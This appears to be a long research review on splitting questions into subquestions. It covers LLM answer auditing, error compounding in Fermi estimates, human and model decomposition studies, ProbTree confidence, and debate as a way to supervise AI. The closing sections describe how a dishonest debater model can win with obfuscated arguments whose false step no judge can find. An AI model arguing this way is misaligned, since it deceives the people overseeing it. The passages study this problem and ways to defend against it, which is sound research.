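Checking every node can take as much work as answering it. If several readers have already answered each question, the reviewer could check only the nodes on which they disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a system called AgentAuditor. The system splits the written reasoning of several models into steps and merges similar steps, producing a tree that branches wherever their reasoning diverges. The branches are rival solutions to one question, not subquestions. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the best-supported branch.

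AgentAuditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote on average across four tests and four ways of organizing the models. Its advantage came from cases where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right. On school arithmetic problems, it picked the right answer in 65% of those cases, compared with 7% for a model that judged the complete solutions. When the majority was right, it overturned the answer 2.7% of the time. At these rates, auditing beats voting if the majority is wrong in more than about 4% of the cases where at least one model is right.

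It used about 970 tokens per question, 45% fewer than the judge of complete solutions. But the main results come from small models, and the gain on school arithmetic was only 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B, for which voting was already right at least 92% of the time.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that auditing can't help when every model makes the same mistake. In the reviewer's sample of 900 reports with known answers, all three failed votes were unanimous, so a check confined to disagreements would have missed them. She could also check a random sample of unanimous answers, which would at least show how common such errors are.

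### Networks of checks that are never wrong

Checks can also support one another when they cover overlapping groups of answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* analyzes networks of such checks with density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes that tracks the share of answers still unresolved after each round of messages.

In the simplest case, each claim belongs to three checks, and each check covers six claims and reports whether the number of true ones is odd or even. A check can settle a claim only if its other five claims are already settled. Let *ε* be the share of claims on which an agent initially abstains, and *x* the chance that a claim is still unresolved when it reports to one of its checks. For that to happen, the agent must have abstained and both of the claim's other checks must have failed to settle it. Each fails with probability 1 −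 (1 − *x*)⁵, so the next value of *x* is

*ε*(1 − (1 − *x*)⁵)².

If 40% of claims start unresolved, repeated rounds bring *x* down to almost zero. If 45% do, *x* gets stuck at 36%, and about 32% of the claims are never resolved. The threshold is about 43%, and near it a small improvement in the agents can determine whether almost all the claims are resolved or many never are.

Most real checks test whether all the claims in a group hold, and a pass on such a check gives more information than a failure. In the paper's example, a proof has four steps and an error in step 3. One check shows that steps 1 and 4 fit together, which confirms both. Another shows that steps 1 to 3 don't fit together. Other agents have already confirmed steps 1 and 2, so the error must be in step 3. If step 2 were also unconfirmed, the failed check wouldn't show which of the two was wrong.

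The layout of the checks also affects how many claims get resolved. In simulations, networks with many short loops, in which a few checks repeatedly cover the same claims, left up to 4.7 times as many claims unresolved as the theory predicts. In another calculation, the share of unresolved claims fell from 33% to 15% when the same amount of failure came from checks that returned no verdict instead of from lost messages.

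All of this assumes that checks are sound, meaning that they may abstain but never certify something false. That assumption is reasonable for software that verifies formal proofs, but it fails for a language model that accepts 30% of wrong answers. If the model mistakenly passed steps 1 to 3 in a single check, every later check would treat all three as settled, including the faulty one.

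## Combining numerical estimates when component errors cancel

A numerical estimate is nearly always off by some amount, so we judge the root answer by the size of its error instead of classifying it as right or wrong, as votes and checks do. An overestimate in one branch can offset an underestimate in another.

Suppose the reviewer has 10,000 trial reports instead of 27 and misreads 1% of them, with each mistake as likely to add a trial to the count as to drop one. She has practically no chance of reading every report correctly, but her 100 or so mistakes mostly cancel out. The total is typically off by only about 10, out of a count in the thousands. If every mistake added a trial, the total would be about 100 too high.

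### Why errors grow with the square root

The 10 is the square root of 100. Squaring the error of a sum gives the squares of the individual errors plus twice the product of every pair. If the errors are independent and lean neither up nor down, the pair products average out to zero and only the squares remain. Parts with typical errors *s*₁ to *s*ₖ therefore give a sum with a typical error of

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²),

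where "typical" means the square root of the average squared error. Nine equal parts, each typically off by 30%, give a total that is typically off by only 10%.

Errors in a product combine the same way on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In base 10, an estimate that is twice the true value has an error of +0.30 and one that is half the true value has an error of −0.30, so the two cancel. If each of *k* factors has a typical log error of *σ*, the product has a typical log error of *σ*√*k*.

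Suppose the reviewer wants to know how many patients worldwide received a placebo in a trial last year. She multiplies five estimates: the number of trials, the share with a placebo group, the planned number of patients per trial, the share of those places that trials filled, and the share of patients who got the placebo. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 2, the typical log error of the product is 0.30 × √5 = 0.67, which is a factor of 4.7. The product would be off by a factor of 32 only if all five errors went in the same direction. If each error is exactly a factor of 2, that happens one time in 16, and 62% of the time the product is off by only a factor of 2.

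This assumes that the errors aren't mostly in the same direction. If she overestimates all five factors by 20%, the product is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the true value. The table compares the two kinds of error.

| Factors | Independent errors, each a factor of 2 | The same errors, all in one direction | A shared 20% bias and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 1.4 |
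| 5 | 4.7 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1,024 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 22 | about a million | 38 |

A 20% bias in every factor produces a log error that grows with *k*, while independent errors of a factor of 2 produce one that grows with √*k*, so the bias contributes more error from 15 factors onward. With five factors and both kinds of error, the product is typically off by a factor of about 6. Even without bias, a correlation of only 0.2 between every pair of log errors raises the typical error of a five-factor product from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 8.

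A sum is much safer in this respect, because a 20% bias in every part produces a 20% bias in the total, however many parts there are. Division also helps. If the reviewer multiplies three factors, divides by two others, and overestimates all five by 20%, the result is only 20% too high.

### When a direct guess is better

Splitting a quantity into parts helps only if a direct guess would have a larger error than the parts combined. With five independent factors, each typically off by a factor of 2, splitting helps only if the direct guess is typically off by more than a factor of 4.7. Someone who could guess the number of placebo patients to within a factor of 3 would therefore be less accurate if she split the question. If her direct guess is typically off by a factor of 10, using five independent factors is more accurate as long as each is typically off by less than a factor of 2.8.

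Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) made this kind of comparison for subjective probabilities in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*. They express the random error of a decomposed estimate in terms of the properties of its component judgments, then calculate how much decomposition changes the error of a direct judgment. An experiment in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* supports splitting in that setting. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, and their answers were more accurate and more consistent on repetition when they judged conditional probabilities that a formula then combined. But a formula for random error doesn't capture a bias that the components share, and a person can repeat a biased estimate consistently.

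The factors also rarely deserve equal attention. Suppose four of the reviewer's five factors are typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the fifth, the number of trials, by a factor of 10. The product is then off by a factor of 11.5. Learning the other four exactly would reduce that only to 10, while narrowing the fifth to a factor of 3.2 would reduce it to 4.1. Because the errors add as squares, the number of trials accounts for 89% of the total. She should look that number up, or split it again if its parts are easier to estimate, rather than refine the other four.

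A wrong fact that nobody suspects can do the same damage. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to check a given numerical answer by splitting the question into parts themselves. People learned to write complete and useful splits, but misinformation about a fact in the split could seriously bias the result.

### Film, tobacco and 66.5 million postcards

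*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reported the first substantial test on people. The researchers randomly divided 151 business school students into two halves. One half estimated quantities about the United States directly, and the other half estimated the parts, which the researchers then combined. The people who chose how to divide each quantity into parts did not know the true answers at the time. The table gives the median error, as a factor, for each group of about 50 students given the problem.

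| Quantity | True answer | Direct guess off by | Split estimate off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families, 1970 | 57 million | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts, 1969 | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid color film, 1970 | 51 million | 21, 10, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco, 1969 | 1.8 billion | 103, 18, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831, 351 | 148, 185 |

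Splitting did worse than direct guessing in only one of the 13 comparisons, and it helped most with the quantities that students knew least about. Splitting the tobacco question required 14 estimates, such as the number of cigars in a pound, yet the share of answers off by a factor of ten or more fell from 64% to 20%. The size of each gain is uncertain, because direct guesses about tobacco were off by a median factor of 103 in one group and 9 in another.

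One bad factor can make a split estimate badly wrong. In the contest, students had to estimate the population of Philadelphia, the share of people in high school, the share of those who took part, and the number of handwritten cards per participant. They probably had a fair idea of the population, and shares can't exceed 100%, so the number of cards was probably the main reason the split estimate was still off by a factor of 148 or more.

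The researchers chose parts that people had good general information about, and choosing such parts takes skill. In a small side test, 11 students who split the two problems themselves did worse on both than 11 who were given a split, though the differences were not significant.

### Gains for large unknown numbers, losses for some small ones

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that splitting an estimate helped only with extreme and uncertain quantities. They began with a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. For six quantities that had more than seven digits and on which guessers disagreed widely, the group's average direct estimate was off by a median factor of 99, and the split estimate by 3.0. For five smaller quantities with closer agreement, such as the number of physicians, the direct estimate was off by a factor of 1.8 and the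 split estimate by 2.3.

These are errors of group averages, in which the scatter between individuals has already largely cancelled. An error of 99 that remains after averaging is mostly bias shared by the whole group. So most of the error that splitting removed on those six problems was bias, which the square-root rule doesn't cover.

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran an experiment with 280 people who had answered an advertisement in a university newspaper. They randomly assigned people to direct or split versions of ten problems. The errors are geometric means, again expressed as factors.

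| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True answer | Direct guess off by | Split estimate off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
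| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat, world, per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and pants were too small to rule out chance. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small ones. The paper's "20-fold improvement" for the large quantities is too high because it comes from subtracting one error factor from the other, which counts a fall from 34 to 1.7 as an improvement of 32. Dividing the factors instead gives improvement ratios between 0.7 and 50, with a geometric mean of 4.7.

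The immigrants problem fails the test for splitting because people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer itself, so no part was easier to estimate than the answer. Even estimates of the United States population, which the split included because people were supposed to know it, were off by a median factor of about 2. Looking up the population would have removed that error.

### Most estimates leaned one way

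MacGregor and Armstrong also report the range that contains the middle half of the estimates, and these ranges show that errors often didn't scatter around the truth. At least three quarters of the direct guesses were too low for the area, the car accidents and the pants. At least three quarters of the split estimates were too high for the shoes, the wheat and the immigrants. For the pants, the direct guesses tended to be too low and the split estimates too high. The direct guesses about immigrants probably tended to be too high already, since their middle half ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, and splitting made the overestimate much larger.

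Such shared biases undermine part of the paper's advice. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend measuring how much people's estimates vary, and guessing directly if the direct guesses vary less than the split estimates. For car accidents, the middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, while the split estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million. A builder who followed this advice would have used the direct guesses, which were off by a factor of 93, rather than the split estimates, which were off by a factor of 1.9. People who share a bias give similar answers, so a builder needs to test both methods on some quantities with known answers to find out which is better.

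People who made split estimates were slightly less overconfident than those who guessed directly. They expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 9% were. Those who guessed directly expected 39%, and 11% were.

*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found little benefit from splitting. The study asked for whole probability distributions instead of single numbers, and compared direct judgments with splits written by either the experimenters or the participants. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants said that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Both findings can be true because, under the square-root rule, five parts can each feel easier to estimate and still give a worse estimate when combined. The studies also used different quantities, and the 1994 results suggest that whether splitting helps depends largely on which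 quantities are chosen.

### Language models on Fermi problems

Researchers test language models on similar questions, called Fermi problems after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for rough estimates from little data. One example is how many golf balls someone would have to put into the oceans to submerge all the land on Earth. In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) gave 556 Fermi problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. An answer lost a third of a point for every factor of ten it was off. More detailed instructions raised GPT-4's average score from 0.466 to 0.500. The higher score corresponds to an average error of about a factor of 30, with errors above a factor of 1,000 counted as 1,000. This is weak evidence about splitting problems into subquestions, because the instructions differed in more than whether they asked for a split, and the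 models are old.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 529 Fermi problems to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Six of the models answered under two sets of instructions. The first asked for an estimate with step-by-step reasoning, and the second told the model to break the quantity into a short chain of factors. The average error was 0.20 orders of magnitude lower with the second set, falling from a factor of roughly 340 to roughly 220.

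However, both sets required the final number before the reasoning, so if a model followed the format, its gain can't have come from multiplying factors it had already written down. The second set also included a warning against dropping powers of ten, which may have helped on its own.

In another test, five models listed the factors for each estimate and software multiplied them. The average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, which suggests that arithmetic was not the weak point. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models chose bad factors, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong intuitive estimate.

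About half of the ordinary answers were off by more than a factor of 100. By the square-root rule, five independent factors would produce errors of that size if each were typically off by a factor of about 8, and the factor lists did even worse. Models can presumably estimate ordinary populations and sizes better than that, so some of the lists may have had a missing factor or a wrong unit. Good estimates of the other factors can't be expected to cancel a faulty split like that. The format may also have contributed, because it required models to list the numbers before checking their units. It also allowed only multiplication and division, so it couldn't express a split like the one for tobacco, which adds up four products.

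### Whether the models' errors cancelled

Fortuna and Bertalanič did not score individual factors, so their data can't show directly whether errors within a list offset each other. But in the final answers, all 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion, much as people guessed too low on several of the large quantities in 1994. If models treat factors the same way, a list of shares, rates and sizes would consist mostly of overestimates, which would compound when multiplied. That would match the high split estimates for shoes and wheat, but it remains a guess without scores for the individual factors.

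Most of the error was also specific to the question, and a model repeated it each time it answered. Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if its answers to each question had not been consistently too high or too low. However, in *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) found that the median of repeated guesses beats a single guess on questions such as how many marbles fit in a cup. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a sizeable gain for one model on questions about objects in containers, where its answers varied more.

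The correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.79 for ordinary answers to 0.15 for factor lists, which suggests that the extra error in the factor lists was mostly scatter. Averaging reduces scatter, but the team in this test had only three answers to average. A larger team might recover some of the lost accuracy, though it may not beat direct guesses.

All of these models answered with extended reasoning off and a 1,024-token limit. Current reasoning models can write out a split, compute the product and try a second approach before they answer, so the loss from listing factors may not apply to them.

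A builder can measure her system's bias before she relies on a product of its estimates. She has it estimate quantities whose values she knows, similar to the ones she will multiply, and records each log error with its sign. If the errors have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and they vary independently around that mean, a product of *k* factors will typically have a log error of √((*km*)² + *ks*²). When single estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, she needs about 60 known quantities to distinguish a 20% bias from none.

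Correcting for the average bias is easy but may not help much. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction on nine tenths of the problems and applied it to the rest, the error of a single answer fell by a median of 2.7%. The correction removed the average bias but not the errors specific to each question. Reducing those requires better information about the factors.

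## Passing confidence from subanswers up to the root

Some subanswers remain uncertain even after votes, checks and repairs, so whoever asked the root question needs to know how far to trust the result. The square-root rule gives a typical error for numerical estimates. When the subanswers are true-or-false claims, each can have a probability, and the merge has to combine those probabilities into one for the parent claim.

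Suppose the reviewer wants to conclude that the drug tested in report 22 works. She splits that claim into five subclaims: the trial had a placebo group, it assigned patients at random, few patients dropped out, the researchers reported the outcome they had planned to measure, and the difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance. Her readers give each subclaim a probability of 95%.

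### The product, the weakest link and a range

Multiplying gives 0.95⁵, or a 77% chance that all five subclaims are true. This is correct if errors in the five are independent.

The weakest-link rule takes the lowest probability, here 95%. This is the highest figure possible, because all five subclaims can't be true more often than the least certain one is. It is correct only if the others are never false when the least certain one is true. Ought's rule of rejecting a tree when any one step failed works like this, since the verdict depends on the lowest-rated step.

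A third approach gives a range for the confidence in the root that holds however the errors are related. The upper bound is the confidence in the weakest subclaim. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the error chances, which is the shortcut from the reliability budget and gives 1 − 5 × 0.05, or 75%. The true figure equals the lower bound if no two subclaims are ever false together.

| Subclaims | Product | Weakest link | Range without assumptions |
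|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 95% | 77% | 95% | 75% to 95% |
| 5 at 95% and 1 at 60% | 46% | 60% | 35% to 60% |
| 27 at 99% | 76% | 99% | 73% to 99% |
| 10 at 90% | 35% | 90% | 0% to 90% |

With ten subclaims at 90% each, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0 to 90%, a range that is almost useless. It is zero when no two subclaims are ever false together, because each is false a tenth of the time and so exactly one is always false. A dishonest arguer can create this pattern on purpose.

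When errors are rare, the product is close to the bottom of the range, so the reviewer loses little by reporting the bottom. The true value is often higher, because readers of a badly written report tend to get several things wrong at once.

### Doubts about the split, and leaves that claim too much

Five true subclaims don't establish that the drug works if, for example, patients could tell which treatment they were getting and no subclaim covers this. If the reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the split covers everything it needs to, she can treat the split's completeness as a sixth subclaim. The product then falls from 77% to 70%, and the range becomes 65% to 90%.

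That 70% is the chance that the argument holds. The chance that its conclusion is true is higher, because the drug may work even if the argument fails. If she would give the drug a 40% chance of working in that case, her confidence in the conclusion should be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 82%.

All of this depends on the readers being calibrated, meaning that answers they give with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. The table shows the product when those answers are right only 98% of the time.

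| Subclaims | Stated confidence in all of them | Actual chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 27 | 76% | 58% |
| 53 | 59% | 34% |

A one-point error in confidence at the leaves becomes a 24-point error at the root of a 53-operation tree. The error is hard to notice at the leaves, because telling 98% accuracy from 99% takes roughly 800 checkable answers. Detecting it at the root takes far fewer trials, but each trial is a whole tree whose correct answer the builder has to know. If 50 trees each have a stated confidence of 77% at the root, chance alone can move the share of correct answers by about 12 points in either direction.

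These rules apply where every subclaim must hold. For other merges, software can randomly mark each subanswer right or wrong according to its probability, carry out the merges, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose the 27 readings in the counting tree are each 95% certain, their errors are independent, and the total is 11. The chance that every reading is right is 25%, but the chance that the true total is 11 is 39%, because some errors cancel. The chance that at least eight trials had a placebo group is 99.9%. If the reviewer suspects that something could mislead many readers at once, she can add it to the simulation as an extra random draw that affects all of them.

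### Six stages at 50% each

Underconfidence also compounds. If readers claim 90% confidence in each of ten subclaims but are right 95% of the time, multiplying their confidences gives 35%, while the actual chance that all ten are right is 60%.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a site about mathematics and AI alignment, describes how someone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing many stages on the way to it, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying. Its example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a chance of at most 50%, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%.

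The main error is a failure to condition. The probability for the fifth stage should be the chance that Trump passes it given that he has passed the first four. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that he is a strong candidate, who passes each stage 95% of the time, and a 60% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each stage 20% of the time. He then has a 50% chance of passing any given stage on its own, but a 29% chance of passing all six. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 90%.

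Arbital adds that people who know this rule still don't adjust far enough when they only imagine the earlier successes. They also overlook other routes to the outcome. For example, Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. Since most people are reluctant to assign a probability as high as 98%, a skeptic can make the final probability as low as he wants by adding stages. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way.

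Critics reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem. The chance that four things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Errors arise when people put in the wrong numbers or count optional stages as required, and both can be corrected. People who gave up multiplication would still be reluctant to use extreme numbers, and that reluctance can make forecasts too high as well as too low. If someone lists ten independent routes to an outcome and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If each route's chance should have been 1%, the correct figure is about 10%.

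The critics seem right about decomposition trees, because some root claims are true only if every subclaim is true, and a builder can compare the probabilities she gets by multiplying with outcomes. Silver's forecast was a single case, and even Arbital allows that a low probability for the nomination may have been reasonable in 2015.

Isolation makes conditioning difficult, though. A reader who sees only the question about dropouts can't take the other four subclaims into account. The reviewer could ask the questions in order ("assuming the trial had a placebo group and assigned patients at random, how likely is it that few dropped out?"), which would give her numbers she can properly multiply. But the next reader may come to believe any assumption she passes along. If she keeps the readers isolated, the range is safer to report.

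### How ProbTree chooses an answer at each node

ProbTree, by Cao and colleagues, passes a confidence up the tree with every answer. One of its test questions asks when the religious order that founded Harvard College arrived in the region served by the newspaper *Rainbow Times*. To answer it, GPT-3 first writes the whole tree of subquestions. The confidence in each split of a question into subquestions is the average log probability that GPT-3 assigned to the words of those subquestions as it wrote them.

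ProbTree then works upward from the leaves. GPT-3 answers each leaf question once from memory and once from retrieved passages, with a short explanation each time. ProbTree uses the average log probability of the explanation as the confidence in each answer and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. On the question of who founded the college, GPT-3 wrongly answered John Harvard because of a misleading passage, but its answer from memory, the Massachusetts General Court, was correct and had higher confidence. On the question of when the Puritans arrived in New England, GPT-3 answered 1620 from memory, but its answer from the passages, 1630, was correct and had higher confidence.

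A node above the leaves has a third candidate, an answer based on the subanswers. With *k* subanswers, its confidence is

(*c*ₛₚₗᵢₜ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ + *c*ₘ)/(*k* + 2),

where *c*ₘ is the confidence in the explanation written at this node. The best of the three candidates goes up to the next level together with its confidence.

Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean of probabilities, which can be much higher than their product. If the split, the explanation and two subanswers are all at 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.95 and the product is 0.81. If one subanswer drops to 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.71, although an answer that needs both subanswers can't be right more than 30% of the time unless the merge repairs the error. Averaging makes sense for choosing between candidates, because a product would nearly always favor the direct answer over one built from many parts. But the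 result isn't the probability that the root is right and shouldn't be reported as one.

Cao and colleagues tested ProbTree on 500 questions from each of three sets. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Question set | Best earlier method | ProbTree | Random choice of candidate | Most common of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
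| HotpotQA | 60.2 | 62.6 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, with a web search result | – | 64.1 | 53.2 | 63.0 |
| MuSiQue | 34.2 | 41.5 | 25.0 | 40.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 71.8 | 52.0 | 70.1 |

The paper reports a gain of 3.9 points on HotpotQA, but that compares ProbTree with a web search result to an earlier method without one. The gain is 2.4 points when the two methods are compared on equal terms.

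Choosing at random lowers the score by 11 to 20 points, but this exaggerates what the confidences contribute, because a random choice often lands on a weak candidate. Dropping the answers from memory lowers it by only 0.5 to 3.1 points, so a fixed preference for the other two kinds of answer might do nearly as well. The comparison with voting is more favorable to ProbTree, which scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than a vote among 15 answers per node, with far fewer calls to the model.

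None of these tests measures calibration. In a pilot study, Cao and colleagues had GPT-3 answer each question five times and kept the answer with the highest confidence. Choosing by their score gave better answers than choosing by GPT-3's own statements of confidence, and they treat this as evidence of better calibration. But picking the best of five only requires that better answers get higher scores, whatever the values of those scores. To turn a score into a probability, a builder would have to run trees with known answers and record how often roots with that score are right. Small and large trees would need separate records, because the average doesn't show how many things had to go right.

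### Arguments in which every step looks almost certain

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument is false even though each of its many steps looks almost certain and nobody can point to the flaw. The problem concerns debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which one model defends an answer and another attacks it before a human judge. In the tree version of debate, the first model splits its claim into subclaims, the second picks one to dispute, and they repeat this with the disputed subclaim until they reach one the judge can check.

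*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Take a very large number that is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into, say, ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong, but neither knows which claim is the false one.

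This is the bottom of the range for ten subclaims at 90%. Multiplying their probabilities gives the false conclusion a 35% chance of being true. Using the weakest link gives it 90%, as would an average like ProbTree's. These errors grow with the number of ranges, since with a million ranges each claim is 99.9999% likely to be true and the conclusion is still false.

Checking branches at random rarely helps. With ten subclaims per split and five levels, a random path has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the flaw. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. A judge can rarely tell the two cases apart by checking one step, because that step is almost certainly correct even in the flawed argument.

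In the prime number example, the quick test gives the judge a reason to reject the conclusion without finding the flaw, but in other cases there may be no such reason that the judge can follow. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem when people debated physics questions. It also affects iterated amplification, where splitting a question can produce subquestions that the model cannot answer correctly.

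### A debate that does not require finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side can win without locating the mistake. One model, the prover, answers the root question, and the other, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.

In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Software draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the current claim would hold given that combination. The prover gains the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. She then picks one subclaim for the next round. At the bottom,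 a person judges the claim, and the prover gains or loses in the same way. The estimator's payoff is always the opposite of hers.

In the prime number example, the estimator gives the root claim a probability of zero and the claim about each of the ten ranges 90%. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one of the ten claims is false. The prover can pick a range and say 90% is too low, but she doesn't know which range contains the factor. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

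An honest prover faces the opposite danger, an estimator that denies a true claim. The estimator's numbers must at some point contradict each other or the human judge, and the stakes rise each round so that the prover's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses. This works only if the contradiction is large enough. If a claim depends on many subclaims, the estimator can reject it by lowering its estimate for each subclaim only slightly.

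A stability condition limits this. A split is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the merged answer is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, however the errors are related. The table applies this definition to a true claim with three subclaims. The last column shows the order of magnitude of the number of debates needed for training to distinguish honesty from lying in a tree of depth five.

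| Needed for the claim to hold | Subclaims that are true | *ρ* | *ρ*⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 | 243 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Any two | 3 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Any one | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If every subclaim must hold, *ρ* is the number of subclaims, for the same reason that error chances add up at the bottom of the range. The protocol then takes as many debates as there are leaves, so it is no more efficient than picking branches at random. It is useful for claims that have more evidence than they need. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of published trials support a drug, and a majority verdict has a *ρ* of 4 however many trials there are.

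### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. First, if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the splits are stable, answering honestly gives her an average payoff of at least a fixed minimum, whatever the estimator does. Second, for every prover there is an estimator, with not much more computing power than she has, that keeps her average payoff for wrong answers close to zero. The second part doesn't require stability, so although an unstable argument for a true claim may lose, instability doesn't let a false claim win on average.

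The computation the estimator needs grows steeply with the number of subclaims per split, because it has to cover every combination of them. By the theorem's formula, going from three subclaims per split to ten multiplies that computation by about seven million. A survey of dozens of trials therefore can't be handled in a single split, even though its majority verdict is stable.

The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. The guarantee covers averages over many questions, not each verdict. According to Irving, it also requires the two models to be similar in ability, because a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator.

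The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the first version of the theorem. It defines stability using each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the earlier subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, had explained the original definition by saying that 90% confidence in each subclaim should give, say, 95% in the main claim. The corrected definition doesn't guarantee that, because all the subclaims might fail together 10% of the time.

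Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on that post but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her opinion, the protocol doesn't solve her original examples because it excluded arguments that need every step. The revision allows them, and the table's first row shows what this requires. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, suggested it should be news to many people that obfuscation can make true arguments lose but can't make false ones win. Barnes answered that rejecting everything that might be obfuscated had always been possible, and that the hard part was telling which of those arguments were sound. The theorem helps with this only where stable arguments exist, and how often they do is an empirical question.

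### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models such as GPT-5-mini stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator to lower its Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

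The estimator's score fluctuated throughout training without steadily improving, and the smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60%. In the debate printed in the paper, the 3-billion-parameter estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the passage. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, rather than merely to the models' size, but their results can't separate the two explanations. They also write that the agents settled on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but they measured almost no change in the smallest prover from its untrained state, so it probably learned very little. A model that can't split a claim coherently or judge a subclaim when given the text doesn't meet the theorem's conditions,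 and Guan and Hou acknowledge this when they say that the results don't refute the protocol.

Their trees were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test obfuscation. They propose first training the estimator by itself on subclaims with known answers, and pitting it against a prover only once its probabilities are reliable.
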